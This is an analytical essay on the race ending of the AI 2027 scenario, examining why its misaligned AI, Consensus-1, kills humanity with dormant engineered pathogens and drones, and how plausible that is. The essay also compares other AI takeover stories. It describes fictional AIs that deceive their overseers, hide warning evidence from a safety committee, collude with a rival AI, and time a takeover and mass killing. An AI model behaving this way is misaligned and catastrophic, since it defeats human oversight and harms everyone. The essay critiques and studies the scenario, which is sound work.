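# Why the AI 2027 race ending depicts a bioweapon killing humanity

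## What the race ending says and what leads up to it

AI 2027 is a scenario about the near future of artificial intelligence that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published online on April 3, 2025. It starts in mid-2025, follows a fictional American company through 2027, then divides into two endings. In the slowdown ending, the company shuts down an AI it no longer trusts and builds safer ones, and a small committee of humans stays in charge. In the race ending, the company keeps using the AI, and in mid-2030 one of that AI's successors kills humanity with engineered pathogens and sends drones after the survivors.

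Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, after he left OpenAI in 2024. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, he, Lifland, Larsen and Dean wrote the content, and Alexander, a well-known blogger, volunteered to rewrite it in a more engaging style. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The AI Futures Project meant the race ending as a forecast. On the scenario's website, it gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". The team wrote the first period, asked what would happen next, and carried on until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and began again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them, and added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful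 outcome from the same starting point. The project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, is instead "a recommendation, not a prediction". Because the race ending is meant as a forecast, it is fair to ask whether the 2030 killing could happen.

AI 2027 acknowledges that, by the point where its endings divide, it is guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most domains, and it compares this to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The team chose to be concrete anyway, because a story that stopped at "the AI finds some way to win" would have lost much of its value. In November 2025 they also added a note about the dates, saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were later. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the whole thing as roughly an 80th-percentile fast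 scenario.

### How the AI gets into position

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between the American company OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain relies on a system named Agent-4 for its research. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. Some of the company's researchers see the warning signs, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. But DeepCent is only two months behind, and a joint company and government committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. That goal includes gathering power and resources and eliminating potential threats.

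Agent-5 wins trust by fairly ordinary means. It reads the company's internal messages, works out what evidence would alarm the committee, and makes sure none appears. By December 2027 it is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, most of whom consider it the best assistant they have ever had. Kokotajlo and his co-authors deliberately avoid giving Agent-5 hypnotic powers of persuasion, and argue that the plot would work even if it were only as skilled as a typical corporate lobbyist.

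The AI could plausibly attempt a coup at this stage, but it holds back because humans could still shut it down. According to a footnote, humans still lead in physical capabilities and have nuclear weapons, so a rash move might stop the AI for good, while starting space colonization a few years late would lose it only a tiny part of the resources within its reach. Because the AI prefers reliability to speed, much of the later plot unfolds slowly, including the long gap between the loss of control and the killing.

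That gap makes the word "takeover" ambiguous. AI 2027 puts the heading "2030: Takeover" over the chapter in which people die, but it also describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. If takeover means the point after which humans can no longer overrule or remove the AI, it happens around the end of 2027. That sense is more useful because it separates the loss of human control from the deaths.

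By mid-2028, Agent-5 is well past the threshold of superintelligence. Lifland, retelling the plot in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), defined superintelligence as an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Agent-5 also thinks at an average of 200 times human speed, so it does about a century of thinking in half a year.

Agent-5 still needs a physical base, and the arms race leads to one. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. Both governments open special economic zones where an AI acts as central planner and the usual regulations do not apply. Human workers build the first factories, following Agent-5's instructions on smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. The factories produce some consumer goods and weapons, but most of their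 output is more manufacturing capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million new robots a month, about the number of cars American factories build in a month today.

Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that a robot economy under superintelligent management could double in about a year by itself, and faster while it can still trade with everyone else. They reason that although the human economy doubles roughly every twenty years, a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. This growth leads to industrial control, meaning command of enough robots, factories, energy and weapons to act in the physical world without human help.

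The Chinese AI could still be an obstacle. It is also misaligned, with somewhat different goals, but the two AIs have already agreed to support each other's interests against the humans. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both countries will retire their AIs in favour of a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The governments believe it will want both nations, and everybody else, to flourish, but it actually carries out a compromise between the two misaligned AIs' goals. This matters for the rest of the plot because it leaves no rival superintelligence that might warn people or fight on their side.

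Consensus-1 then waits, and life is very good. Most diseases have cures, poverty is over, and people who no longer have useful work live on a luxurious basic income. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but each quiet week makes people more confident that they will not. The robot economy keeps growing. By early 2030 it has filled the old zones, new zones around the world and large parts of the ocean, and the only room left is where people live. Consensus-1 asks for permission to expand there and gets it with little trouble.

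### The killing, claim by claim

AI 2027 describes the killing in three sentences, but it brings up AI-made bioweapons from its first pages. In late 2025, OpenBrain's model could give terrorists substantial help with bioweapons, and the company assures the government that the model will refuse. Two years later, a newspaper story about a leaked memo mentions "off-the-charts bioweapons capabilities". By that December, the public dismisses the danger as a false alarm because no attack has happened.

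Consensus-1 kills people because they are in the way. For about three months it builds around them, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, until it finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment". Nobody has rebelled, and AI 2027 has already made clear that a rebellion would fail. Agent-5's instruction to eliminate potential threats could suggest a second motive, but the passage gives only the obstruction. That motive is a little weak, given that Lifland himself thinks keeping humans alive would require very little from such an AI.

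Consensus-1 begins the attack by releasing a dozen biological weapons in major cities. AI 2027 does not identify them or describe their origin. The pathogens spread quietly and infect "almost everyone". AI 2027 does not give the number of people who escape infection, but it could still be large. With about eight billion people alive, a spread that missed one person in a thousand would leave eight million uninfected.

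In the race ending, the infection kills nobody until Consensus-1 triggers the deaths with a chemical spray. As a plot device, this lets the infection finish spreading before anyone dies, so nobody has a reason to respond while a response might still help. As a forecast, it is the least supported step in the passage. AI 2027 does not explain the trigger, cites nothing for it, and does not mention that the spray, like the infection, would have to reach people all over the world. The robot economy, by comparison, has an appendix with growth rates and historical reference points.

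Most people are dead within hours. This is certainly mass death, the death of a large share of humanity with survivors who could continue the species. Extinction requires the death of every human, or of so many that the rest cannot sustain a population. It is impossible to tell from the text whether the pathogens alone would have caused extinction, because AI 2027 calls the survivors "few" without giving a number. Its examples are preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines, who were out of reach when the infection spread. It does not mention anyone who caught the pathogens and survived.

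The pathogens cause the mass death, and drones then kill the survivors, completing the extinction. AI 2027 gives the drones half a sentence and does not discuss how they would find the survivors. Whether that search could succeed depends on what control of industry actually makes possible.

Finally, robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". AI 2027 adds the passage's only footnote here, saying that arguably only a few people actually died, and then repeating "Arguably" as its own sentence. The joke draws on a real position in the philosophy of personal identity. If the information in someone's brain makes them who they are, then a sufficiently good copy preserves them, and only the people whose brains the robots failed to scan have died.

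Even a reader who accepts that view should hesitate to apply it here, because a stored scan that nobody runs has no experiences and does nothing, and no one in the story is ever revived. In the closing paragraph, the scans and genomes of humans sit in a memory bank with those of the animals and plants, the "sole surviving artifacts" of an earlier era. Humans as a species are gone, and the closest living things to them are bioengineered creatures, related to humans roughly as corgis are to wolves, that spend their days in office-like rooms approving of whatever appears on the screens.

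### The shorter version on the summary page

Many readers will have met the ending in a different form on the scenario website's summary page, where the AI Futures Project writes that once enough robots exist "the AI releases a bioweapon, killing all humans". This version reduces the dozen weapons to one, which kills everybody, and omits the spray, the drones and the brain scans. Consensus-1 is missing too, because the race half of the summary leaves out the treaty between the two AIs.

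The summary also changes the stated reason, from an AI that runs short of room to one that waits until it has built enough robots. The two accounts are compatible, since the shortage of land explains why Consensus-1 wants people gone and the robots explain why it no longer needs them. Alexander gave the second explanation when he launched the scenario, writing that a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030 because by then it would have automated enough of the economy to survive without them. In Lifland's retelling for Filan, the bioweapon kills "most of the humans or almost all the humans", which is closer to the full text than to the summary.

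Leaving the drones out of the summary changes the claim. Someone who reads only the summary learns that a disease kills every human being, and the natural reply is that diseases leave survivors. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede this in the full text, where machines from an industrial base that the AIs have been building since 2028 kill the survivors. Their extinction claim therefore has two parts, that pathogens could kill most people before anyone reacted and that an AI with industrial control could find and kill the rest. An argument that no pandemic would ever reach the last submarine crew refutes only the summary's sentence, while an argument that the AI could never have acquired its factories and robots would damage both versions.

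## What the authors say about the choice and how sure they are

The people who wrote the race ending are much surer that humans would lose control of a misaligned superintelligence than that it would then kill them. They have said very little about why they chose a bioweapon. When Lifland retold the plot to Filan, he said the team thinks that once misaligned AIs are running everything and everyone defers to them, "it's overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each be enough to produce the result. For the scenario, they then "posited" a bioweapon as the mechanism.

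He did not say which result he meant, and a listener could easily take it to be extinction. But later in the same conversation, he put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, and recalled that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. So he presumably meant that the AIs' ability to do whatever they like with humanity is overdetermined, not that they would use it to kill everyone.

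Lifland doubts that the AI would have a motive to kill everyone. He thinks an AI in Consensus-1's position could move everyone to Antarctica and lose only a little industrial growth. It might do so because it cared about humans very slightly, which would be enough if sparing them required almost no sacrifice. He also suggests acausal trade, a proposed form of bargaining in which parties that cannot communicate do each other favours because each predicts that the other will do the same. An AI might spare humans as its side of such a bargain with aliens who care about them. But Lifland allows that an AI might find human bodies annoying, or a small risk, and kill people but scan their brains, which is roughly what happens in the scenario.

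The passage in which the AI kills humanity gives no such odds. Lifland said the team added a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were. But the two endings differ over whether the company slows down, and neither shows a misaligned AI taking full control and leaving people alive, an outcome many of the authors considered about as likely as extinction. A reader of both endings could reasonably conclude that the team expected loss of control to mean death.

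### Where forecasting gives way to guessing

Kokotajlo and colleagues mark two points in the story where their confidence drops, the first at the end of 2026. Until then, they mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research, which makes the trends hard to predict. During that year, the story's AI goes from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. They think this progress could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than they depict.

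The second point is October 2027, just before the endings divide. In a box headed "Our uncertainty continues to increase", they admit that they are guessing at the strategy of a player stronger than they are. They add that they are "not particularly attached" to this version of events. They explored many other branches while writing, and they invite readers to write their own, starting from wherever they think the story first goes wrong.

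The killing comes more than two and a half years after that warning. It depends on everything the team had already called guesswork and on a world economy that superintelligences have rebuilt. A reader in the question session that Astral Codex Ten hosted for the team found the story up to the end of 2027 much more believable than what follows, because the obstacles to making physical things (slow experiments, long lead times, knowledge gained only on the job) seem to disappear at the start of 2028. Another participant answered that a thousand geniuses with tireless robots might get past many of those obstacles, but doubted that it would happen by 2028.

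Lifland told Filan that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. On the large questions, such as when the AI arrives, whether it is misaligned and how far governments get involved, they tried to write what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in many specifics, knowing that each was improbable. Lifland's example was the AIs coming to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge and power. He remembered the team giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

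The team did not know what goals an AI would have, so it listed hypotheses, used the one it found most likely in the story, and published the list as a supplement. The other supplements cover computing power, timelines, the speed of AI progress and security, and none lists ways of killing people. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the team considered more than one method. Lifland gave no probability for the bioweapon. His account suggests that it belongs with the specifics, though he did not say so.

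When Filan asked why an AI that was superintelligent by the end of 2027 would wait until 2030 to kill humanity, Lifland answered that the authors did not feel strongly about the number and had not thought much about the exact timing. The AI would delay somewhat to be sure it could survive on its own, and Lifland could think of little risk to it from waiting except a freak natural disaster, such as a solar flare or an asteroid. These reasons explain why the killing comes after the industrial build-up, but mid-2030 is more or less a placeholder.

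### How little space the killing gets

The killing takes up about seventy words. Elsewhere in the race ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues use four expandable boxes to argue for steps a reader might doubt. These cover how Agent-4 comes to understand its own workings, persuasion, treaties between superintelligences, and the growth of the robot economy. The robot box runs to more than 500 words, with reference points ranging from wartime factories to algae, and the persuasion box to about 250. All four boxes appear in or before the 2028 chapter. The killing has no box, only a footnote about the brain scans.

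The team faced a similar difficulty in the persuasion box. The authors write that claims of irresistible persuasion "naturally engender skepticism", so they have Agent-5 stick to ordinary lobbying, which they say probably understates its real power. This lets a reader who thinks mind control is nonsense still accept the plot.

AI 2027 has a box arguing that its plot would work without an irresistibly persuasive AI, but it has no similar box for the bioweapon. Pathogens that infect nearly everyone and stay dormant until a chemical triggers them are at least as hard to accept as such an AI. Lifland's word "overdetermined" suggests the authors believe the plot would also work with a plainer method, and they could have said so in a similar box.

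The closest thing to an explanation came three months after publication. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had called such a clean annihilation unlikely in a critique. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, conceded in the comments that his gut feeling was that whatever really happens will be "a lot less... clean" than the scenario, because history is usually messy and chaotic. He could imagine "a messy war" instead of a single decapitating strike. He explained that the team had been "under pressure to keep things simple and wordcount low".

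He did not think this improved humanity's prospects much. If the first superintelligence is deceptive and misaligned, and both its developer and the American government trust it, he thought the AI would be more skilled than its opponents and also in a stronger position. But he called the situation "pretty grim", which is a weaker claim than extinction, and did not say whether he expected a messy war to kill everyone.

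A messy war would give people at least some chance to hide, organize and destroy machines, whereas in the race ending nobody has time to respond. Such a war also fits badly with the character of Consensus-1, which delays its betrayal for unusually long by human standards to be more certain of success. An AI that patient should be trying to avoid the kind of conflict that Kokotajlo can imagine. If his gut feeling is right, either the AI overestimates its own strength or something forces it to move before it is ready, and neither happens in the race ending.

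Pressure to keep the word count low plausibly explains why the passage is short. It does not explain the choice of a pathogen, since "robots kill everyone" would have been even shorter. The pressure also did not affect every part equally. In an appendix on how Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models, Kokotajlo and colleagues specify the number of servers involved and the size of the fragments in which the files leave the building.

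That contrast might suggest that the authors kept the biology vague to avoid helping anyone build a weapon, but this is conjecture. Kokotajlo gave simplicity and length as his reasons in the July comment and did not mention hazardous information. The authors may also have had more to say about stolen files than about disease. The four people who wrote the scenario's content describe backgrounds in AI research, AI policy, computer science and forecasting, and one of them had written a separate forecast about security at AI companies.

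### What detail does to probability

Naming a specific method of killing humanity makes the story less likely to come true. Under the conjunction rule, two things can never be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. Each detail an author adds therefore makes the whole story less probable, unless that detail was already certain, even though it also makes the story easier to picture.

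People often judge a specific description more probable than a general one that includes it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in a 1983 paper, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman named Linda, who was bright and outspoken and had been deeply concerned with social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

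Another experiment in the same paper is closer to AI 2027 because it used professional forecasters. Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. Adding a cause more than tripled the estimate, even though an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

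The pathogen could affect readers of AI 2027 in the same way. "The AI kills everyone" is hard to imagine, but readers can follow a silent infection and a chemical trigger step by step. They may come away thinking extinction is more likely without having learned anything about its probability.

As an illustration, suppose that extinction follows takeover in 50% of cases, and that engineered pathogens, with drones to kill the survivors, account for a tenth of those. The chance of extinction this way is then 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. The 50% is close to what Lifland remembers many of the authors believing, but the tenth is invented. The scene as written would be at most 5% likely, because AI 2027 also specifies a dozen weapons, a chemical spray, a date of mid-2030 and brain scanning. If all those extra details had an even chance of being right, the figure would fall to 2.5%. These figures assume that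 takeover has already happened. Someone who gave takeover a 20% chance would multiply the 2.5% by 0.2, which leaves 0.5%.

The same arithmetic limits how much a critic can lower the estimate by attacking the scene. In the example, other methods account for 45 of the 50 percentage points. Proof that the pathogen plan could never work would still leave the chance of extinction after takeover at 45% or more, depending on how often the AI would switch to another method. It would be a mistake to judge the likelihood of extinction by how vivid or unlikely this one scene is.

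### The defence of concrete scenarios, and the complaint that this one is a thriller

Lifland told Filan that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specific hypotheses is valuable even when any particular one is improbable. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their task "impossible" and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go, except with even less history to draw on. They think it is still worth attempting because working through a whole scenario makes them notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss, which is the same reason the American military plays out a war over Taiwan.

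Lifland said the team spent a while trying to write a slowdown ending in which making the AI safe takes longer than two or three months. They could not find a version that seemed realistic, because it required very generous assumptions about how governments would behave. They might never have noticed this problem if they had argued for slowing down only in the abstract.

He also defended including unlikely events. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. An author who always writes the most likely event for the next month will never include one, but the chance of at least one in the five years from mid-2025 to mid-2030 is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84%. A realistic story therefore needs some strange events, even though the ones the author picks will probably be wrong. Lifland thought the team had perhaps included too few, and he recognized that each one gives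 critics something to attack.

Concreteness should also help people disagree productively. Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write an alternative scenario of a few pages, running to about 2035, that showed how the misaligned AIs fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who builds the defensive tools and when. Lifland was somewhat disappointed with readers' responses in general, because few of the alternative scenarios they submitted were as good as he had hoped. The killing passage did lead to a productive disagreement, though. Because it named a method, Buterin had something specific to dispute, and Kokotajlo responded that he expected events to be messier.

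The team also cites its forecasting record. In August 2021 Kokotajlo published a scenario for the following years in which he anticipated models that reason step by step, heavy spending on running models as well as training them, American controls on chip exports, and $100 million training runs. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that someone who missed the publication date could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the period. The scenario is good evidence that Kokotajlo can forecast AI development a few years ahead, but much weaker evidence that he can predict how a superintelligence would attack people, because there are no trends to extend and no earlier forecasts to check.

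Kokotajlo and colleagues say that concrete predictions let everyone see years later who was right. This is already happening with the dates. By the time of Lifland's interview, which Filan published in August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI better than top human experts at practically every cognitive task had moved from 2028 to 2030, and Lifland's from about 2031 to 2035. Lifland thought recent progress might soon bring his date forward a little, and he said the single most likely year was still around 2028 or 2029 for both of them. But if the forecast that humanity is killed came true, nobody would be left to check it.

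According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed Kokotajlo's more dire scenarios as speculative fiction and argued that stories of doom distract from present problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* was friendlier. It recommended reading the text both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction from the culture of the AI companies, written to win the reader over to its authors' millenarian beliefs.

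The complaint has some basis in how the team worked. The website credits Alexander with the fun parts and the others with the boring parts, and Lifland thinks Alexander's rewriting probably contributed a lot to the scenario's success. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast on AI risk, estimated that about a million people visited the site in its first few weeks. Lifland also said the team chose a story partly because it feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument. That is a sensible way to reach people, but Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters also made their mistake because a scenario felt real.

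Calling AI 2027 a thriller does not refute it, because a gripping forecast can still be correct. For most of the race ending, a sceptical reader can ignore the drama and look at the reasoning in the boxes and supplements. The complaint is strongest for the killing, because the boxes and supplements give no such reasoning for it.

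## Why a pathogen rather than another weapon

Kokotajlo and colleagues have never explained why Consensus-1 uses disease, apart from Kokotajlo's remark about keeping the story simple and short. Any fuller explanation is a reconstruction from the plot, based on what the story would lose with a different weapon, and they might not agree with all of it.

### What a pathogen does for the plot

Consensus-1 kills people because it has run out of room, so it would avoid a weapon that ruins the land or the machines on it. A disease leaves buildings, power lines and datacentres intact. It also leaves the victims' brains for the robots to scan, which a nuclear explosion would not.

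A pathogen harms people without harming robots. A human attacker would risk infecting its own soldiers and workers, but Consensus-1 has almost no human workers left to protect. By late 2029 in the scenario, only a few niche trades still sell anything to the robot economy, such as finding old equipment and taking it to collection sites for scrap.

The attack also comes without warning, but only because the trigger is delayed. Most deadly diseases kill some people while they are still spreading, which gives others some warning. Clymer, in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), imagines an AI-made pandemic of this kind. Hospitals in 30 cities report hundreds of patients, and thousands more people fall ill the next day. Within days people have emptied the shops, most countries order lockdowns, and the United States and China, which are at war, arrange an emergency treaty. These measures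 fail to save most people, but governments have time to act.

Finally, readers already accept that pandemics are dangerous, and most have lived through one. This kind of plausibility mattered to at least one author, Alexander, who explains in his *Book Review* (2025) that he joined the AI 2027 team because it had found a way to write about superintelligence that did not sound like bad science fiction. He thinks everything in such a story should sound "eerily normal given the technologies involved". A disease fits that goal better than most ways of killing eight billion people. But in the same review, Alexander lists bioweapons among the plot twists in another takeover story that give readers a chance to say it "sounds kind of crazy".

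Each of the obvious alternatives lacks at least one of these advantages.

| Weapon | Spares factories and datacentres | Harms people but not machines | Gives no warning | Readers already accept the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Yes | Yes | Only with a delayed trigger | Yes |
| Nuclear war | No | No | No, though the warning is short | Yes |
| Open robot war | Partly | No | No | Partly |
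| Starvation | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Consensus-1 could probably fight a nuclear war, since both countries built new missiles in 2029 that are harder to intercept. But nuclear war suits an attacker who wants to cripple an industrial economy, and Consensus-1 would be bombing one that it owns. In Clymer's story, American and Chinese nuclear missiles destroy much of the infrastructure in Russian cities after Russia surrenders to the AI.

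In an open robot war, Consensus-1 would lose some machines, and everybody would know that the war had begun. The strongest alternative to the pathogen is already in AI 2027, which describes swarms of insect-sized drones that by 2029 can poison soldiers before anyone notices them. If Consensus-1 used these drones on civilians, they would spare the factories and give hardly any warning, and the plot would need neither a dormant disease nor a chemical spray.

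The number of drones required is a weak reason to prefer a pathogen, even though a disease multiplies as it spreads and somebody has to build every drone. At the end of 2028 the factories produce a million robots a month. If output doubled once a year from then on, they would add about 32 million more by mid-2030, or one for every 250 people. This estimate is low, because the authors expect faster growth while the robot economy can trade with humans, and a factory could presumably make many tiny drones with the materials for one full-sized robot.

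Consensus-1 could starve humanity without a weapon, but this would be slow. It is already covering prairies with solar panels, and prairies include some of the world's best grain land. If it continued, the food supply would eventually fail while the machines kept running. Hunger would then take weeks or months to kill, and people would see it coming. An AI that found humans an impediment might also choose a faster method.

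Molecular nanotechnology means machines built with atomic precision, some of them small enough to enter the body. In theory it could do everything the pathogen does, including take people by surprise, but it is much harder to believe in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, uses it as his standard example in *AGI Ruin* (2022) and argues that detailed analysis has already shown that physics allows it. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critique of his example, describes the relevant research as "fairly dead at the moment", though one commenter replied that two or perhaps three private companies were working on it. Ordinary readers may still dismiss the whole plot if it depends on machines they have never heard of.

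### Whether Consensus-1 needed a surprise

A surprise attack makes most sense for someone who might lose an open fight, but by late 2029 everyone in the story knows that the AIs would completely overpower humanity. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that most people would not resist, because the AIs have captured the political institutions so thoroughly. Consensus-1 could therefore announce its plans and send in the robots.

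The scenario's best answer is its footnote on why Agent-5 doesn't attempt a coup in December 2027, two and a half years before the killing. Agent-5 "cares much more about reliability than speed at this point", and Consensus-1 has the same preference.

An AI with these priorities would prepare carefully even for a fight it was almost certain to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open war would succeed 99% of the time and a surprise attack 99.9% of the time. An AI that maximizes its expected resources should choose the surprise attack if preparing it means losing less than 1 − 0.99/0.999, or about 0.9%, of the resources within its reach. If the footnote is right that a delay of several years would lose only a tiny part of those resources, a few months of preparation are easily worth it.

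The footnote's details fit 2027 better than 2030. In the footnote, humans still lead in physical capabilities and have access to nuclear weapons. By 2030 they have lost the physical lead, and AIs have been working inside both countries' armed forces since 2028. AI 2027 does not specify who controls the warheads in 2030. If some people could still launch them, or could wreck datacentres by hand, a surprise attack would spare Consensus-1 some damage. But the footnote is about an AI that might be permanently defeated, and nothing in the last chapters suggests that Consensus-1 still could be.

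An AI that valued reliability might also distrust this plan. The infection has to go unnoticed, the pathogens have to stay dormant, and the spray has to reach everyone. If each step independently had a 99% chance of working, the whole plan would work about 97% of the time, which is less than the 99% assumed for open war.

The plan makes sense again if the robots are a fallback. Suppose Consensus-1 tries the pathogens first and fights an open war only if they fail. Its chance of winning is then 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.99, or about 99.97%, which is higher than with either method alone. This assumes that a failed attack leaves humans no better prepared for the war, which is reasonable because they could hardly resist anyway.

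Once Consensus-1 has decided to kill everyone, a preference for reliability can explain why it would attack by surprise, but not why it would use a pathogen, because drones could also attack without warning. The preference explains the decision to kill even less. Governments had just let Consensus-1 build in populated areas, so an AI that disliked unnecessary risk could have asked them to move people out of the way.

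### Disease in other takeover stories

In some other writers' scenarios, the disease comes earlier, before the AI has its own factories, so it serves a different purpose.

Clymer, an AI safety researcher, calls his story his worst nightmare, not a prediction. His AI, U3, has taken control of datacentres but has very few robots. It uses disease as an "equalizer" to reduce humanity's physical control to its own level, and then expects to rebuild industry faster than anyone else. Clymer writes that a bioweapon "would not guarantee victory", since submarine crews and pilots in shelters could still attack U3's new bases. U3 therefore first tricks the United States and China into a war that uses up most of their conventional long-range missiles in two weeks. It also tries to start a nuclear war but fails.

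By January 2027 only 3% of the world's population, about 240 million people, is alive. U3 has protected a group of human allies from the disease because it needs their labour. By 2031 robots outnumber human workers and U3 could kill the survivors, but a "grain of morality" leads it to keep them in glass domes. One commenter objected that 3% of humanity could not maintain the industry an AI depends on, so U3 would soon stop working too. That would be a serious problem for any AI that attacked early, and Consensus-1 avoids it by waiting until robots can do the work.

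Clymer says he found the weapon hard to write. He had not studied biology seriously since high school, and he warns that his guesses are "probably wildly off". His story is also weak evidence that different people independently choose disease as the weapon, because he thanks Kokotajlo and Larsen for conversations that inspired it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a similar story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their AI, Sable, needs people to keep its datacentres running. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable looks for a way to weaken human control without damaging the technology it relies on. It causes a pandemic that kills 10% of humanity in six months. Survivors devote the world's AI chips to running a version of Sable that designs treatments, and robots replace the dead workers. The disease makes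 people dependent on the AI and ends their resistance to automation.

Humanity goes extinct later, after Sable becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares think Sable would probably kill the remaining people directly, but they also describe ways everyone could die as a side effect of its construction projects, such as waste heat that boils the oceans or solar collectors that destroy crops.

Alexander dislikes Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable story because he thinks it is needlessly dramatic. He suspects they included hacking and bioweapons so that their AI would seem to have "earned" its power in a literary sense. In AI 2027, people instead gradually give the AI control of the economy because that makes economic sense. Its bioweapon cannot be meant to make the AIs' power seem earned, since by 2030 they have been running much of the economy for about two years.

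U3 and Sable use disease because they are still weak, and they spare some people because they still need human help. Consensus-1 has robots that make people unnecessary, so it can kill everyone without losing help it needs. Those robots also give it other ways to kill people, so a pathogen seems less necessary in AI 2027 than in the other two stories.

In the coda of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat the details of their story, including the plague, as illustrations and predict only that humanity would lose. On the book's website, they explain in "Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?" that they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario" and tried to convey how many options an escaped AI would have.

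Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* uses tiny machines rather than a disease. They spread around the world, enter people's bodies unnoticed and kill everyone "within the same second". The race ending has almost the same sequence, but it uses pathogens instead of machines, and drones to kill the people who survive. The important difference is that Yudkowsky's AI could also use nanotechnology to replace human industry. A pathogen can only kill, so the AIs in AI 2027 have to spend years building robots and factories before they can do without people.

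*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), by the philanthropic grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, lists bioweapons as one example alongside robots that build military equipment and AIs that infiltrate computer systems until they can disable or control most of the other side's equipment. Karnofsky argues that AIs would not have to be smarter than people to win. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. His definition of defeat is that humans could be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", so his argument allows for survivors.

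The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one of the earliest detailed accounts of an AI takeover in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, outlines a plan in which the AI improves itself, prepares in secret and then acts openly, "perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition". The outline doesn't mention disease or any other weapon, and the word "perhaps" leaves open whether anyone survives. Bostrom's AI would kill people because they might fight back, which is a much better reason for a surprise attack than the one in AI 2027, where the AI kills people because they take up space.

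### Why experts already linked AI with biology

By 2026, an AI-made pathogen was a common fear in the AI industry. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that when its journalists privately asked AI leaders which risk worried them most, almost all named a killer pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly to stop. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman and Meta's Alexandr Wang had signed an open letter about AI-derived bioweapons. Axios considered the danger plausible but unlikely.

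Axios also described a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which 272 researchers assessed 24 risks from AI. They estimated a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI's dangerous capabilities, and the same chance of one from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. Both estimates assume that people try to reduce the risk. Without those efforts, the estimates exceed 20%.

The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A million deaths would be about one in 8,000 people worldwide, and a large cyberattack could do $100 billion in damage without killing anyone. So the 12% is not an estimate of the chance of a deadly pandemic, let alone extinction.

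AI companies had become more worried too. In December 2025, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. AI 2027 had predicted something close to this for the same months. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, a level meant to correspond to the risks of a laboratory that studies potentially lethal but treatable diseases. Anthropic did not think the model needed Level 4, but was unsure how its test results would translate into help for a real attacker. Both companies have released more capable models since then, so these judgments are dated.

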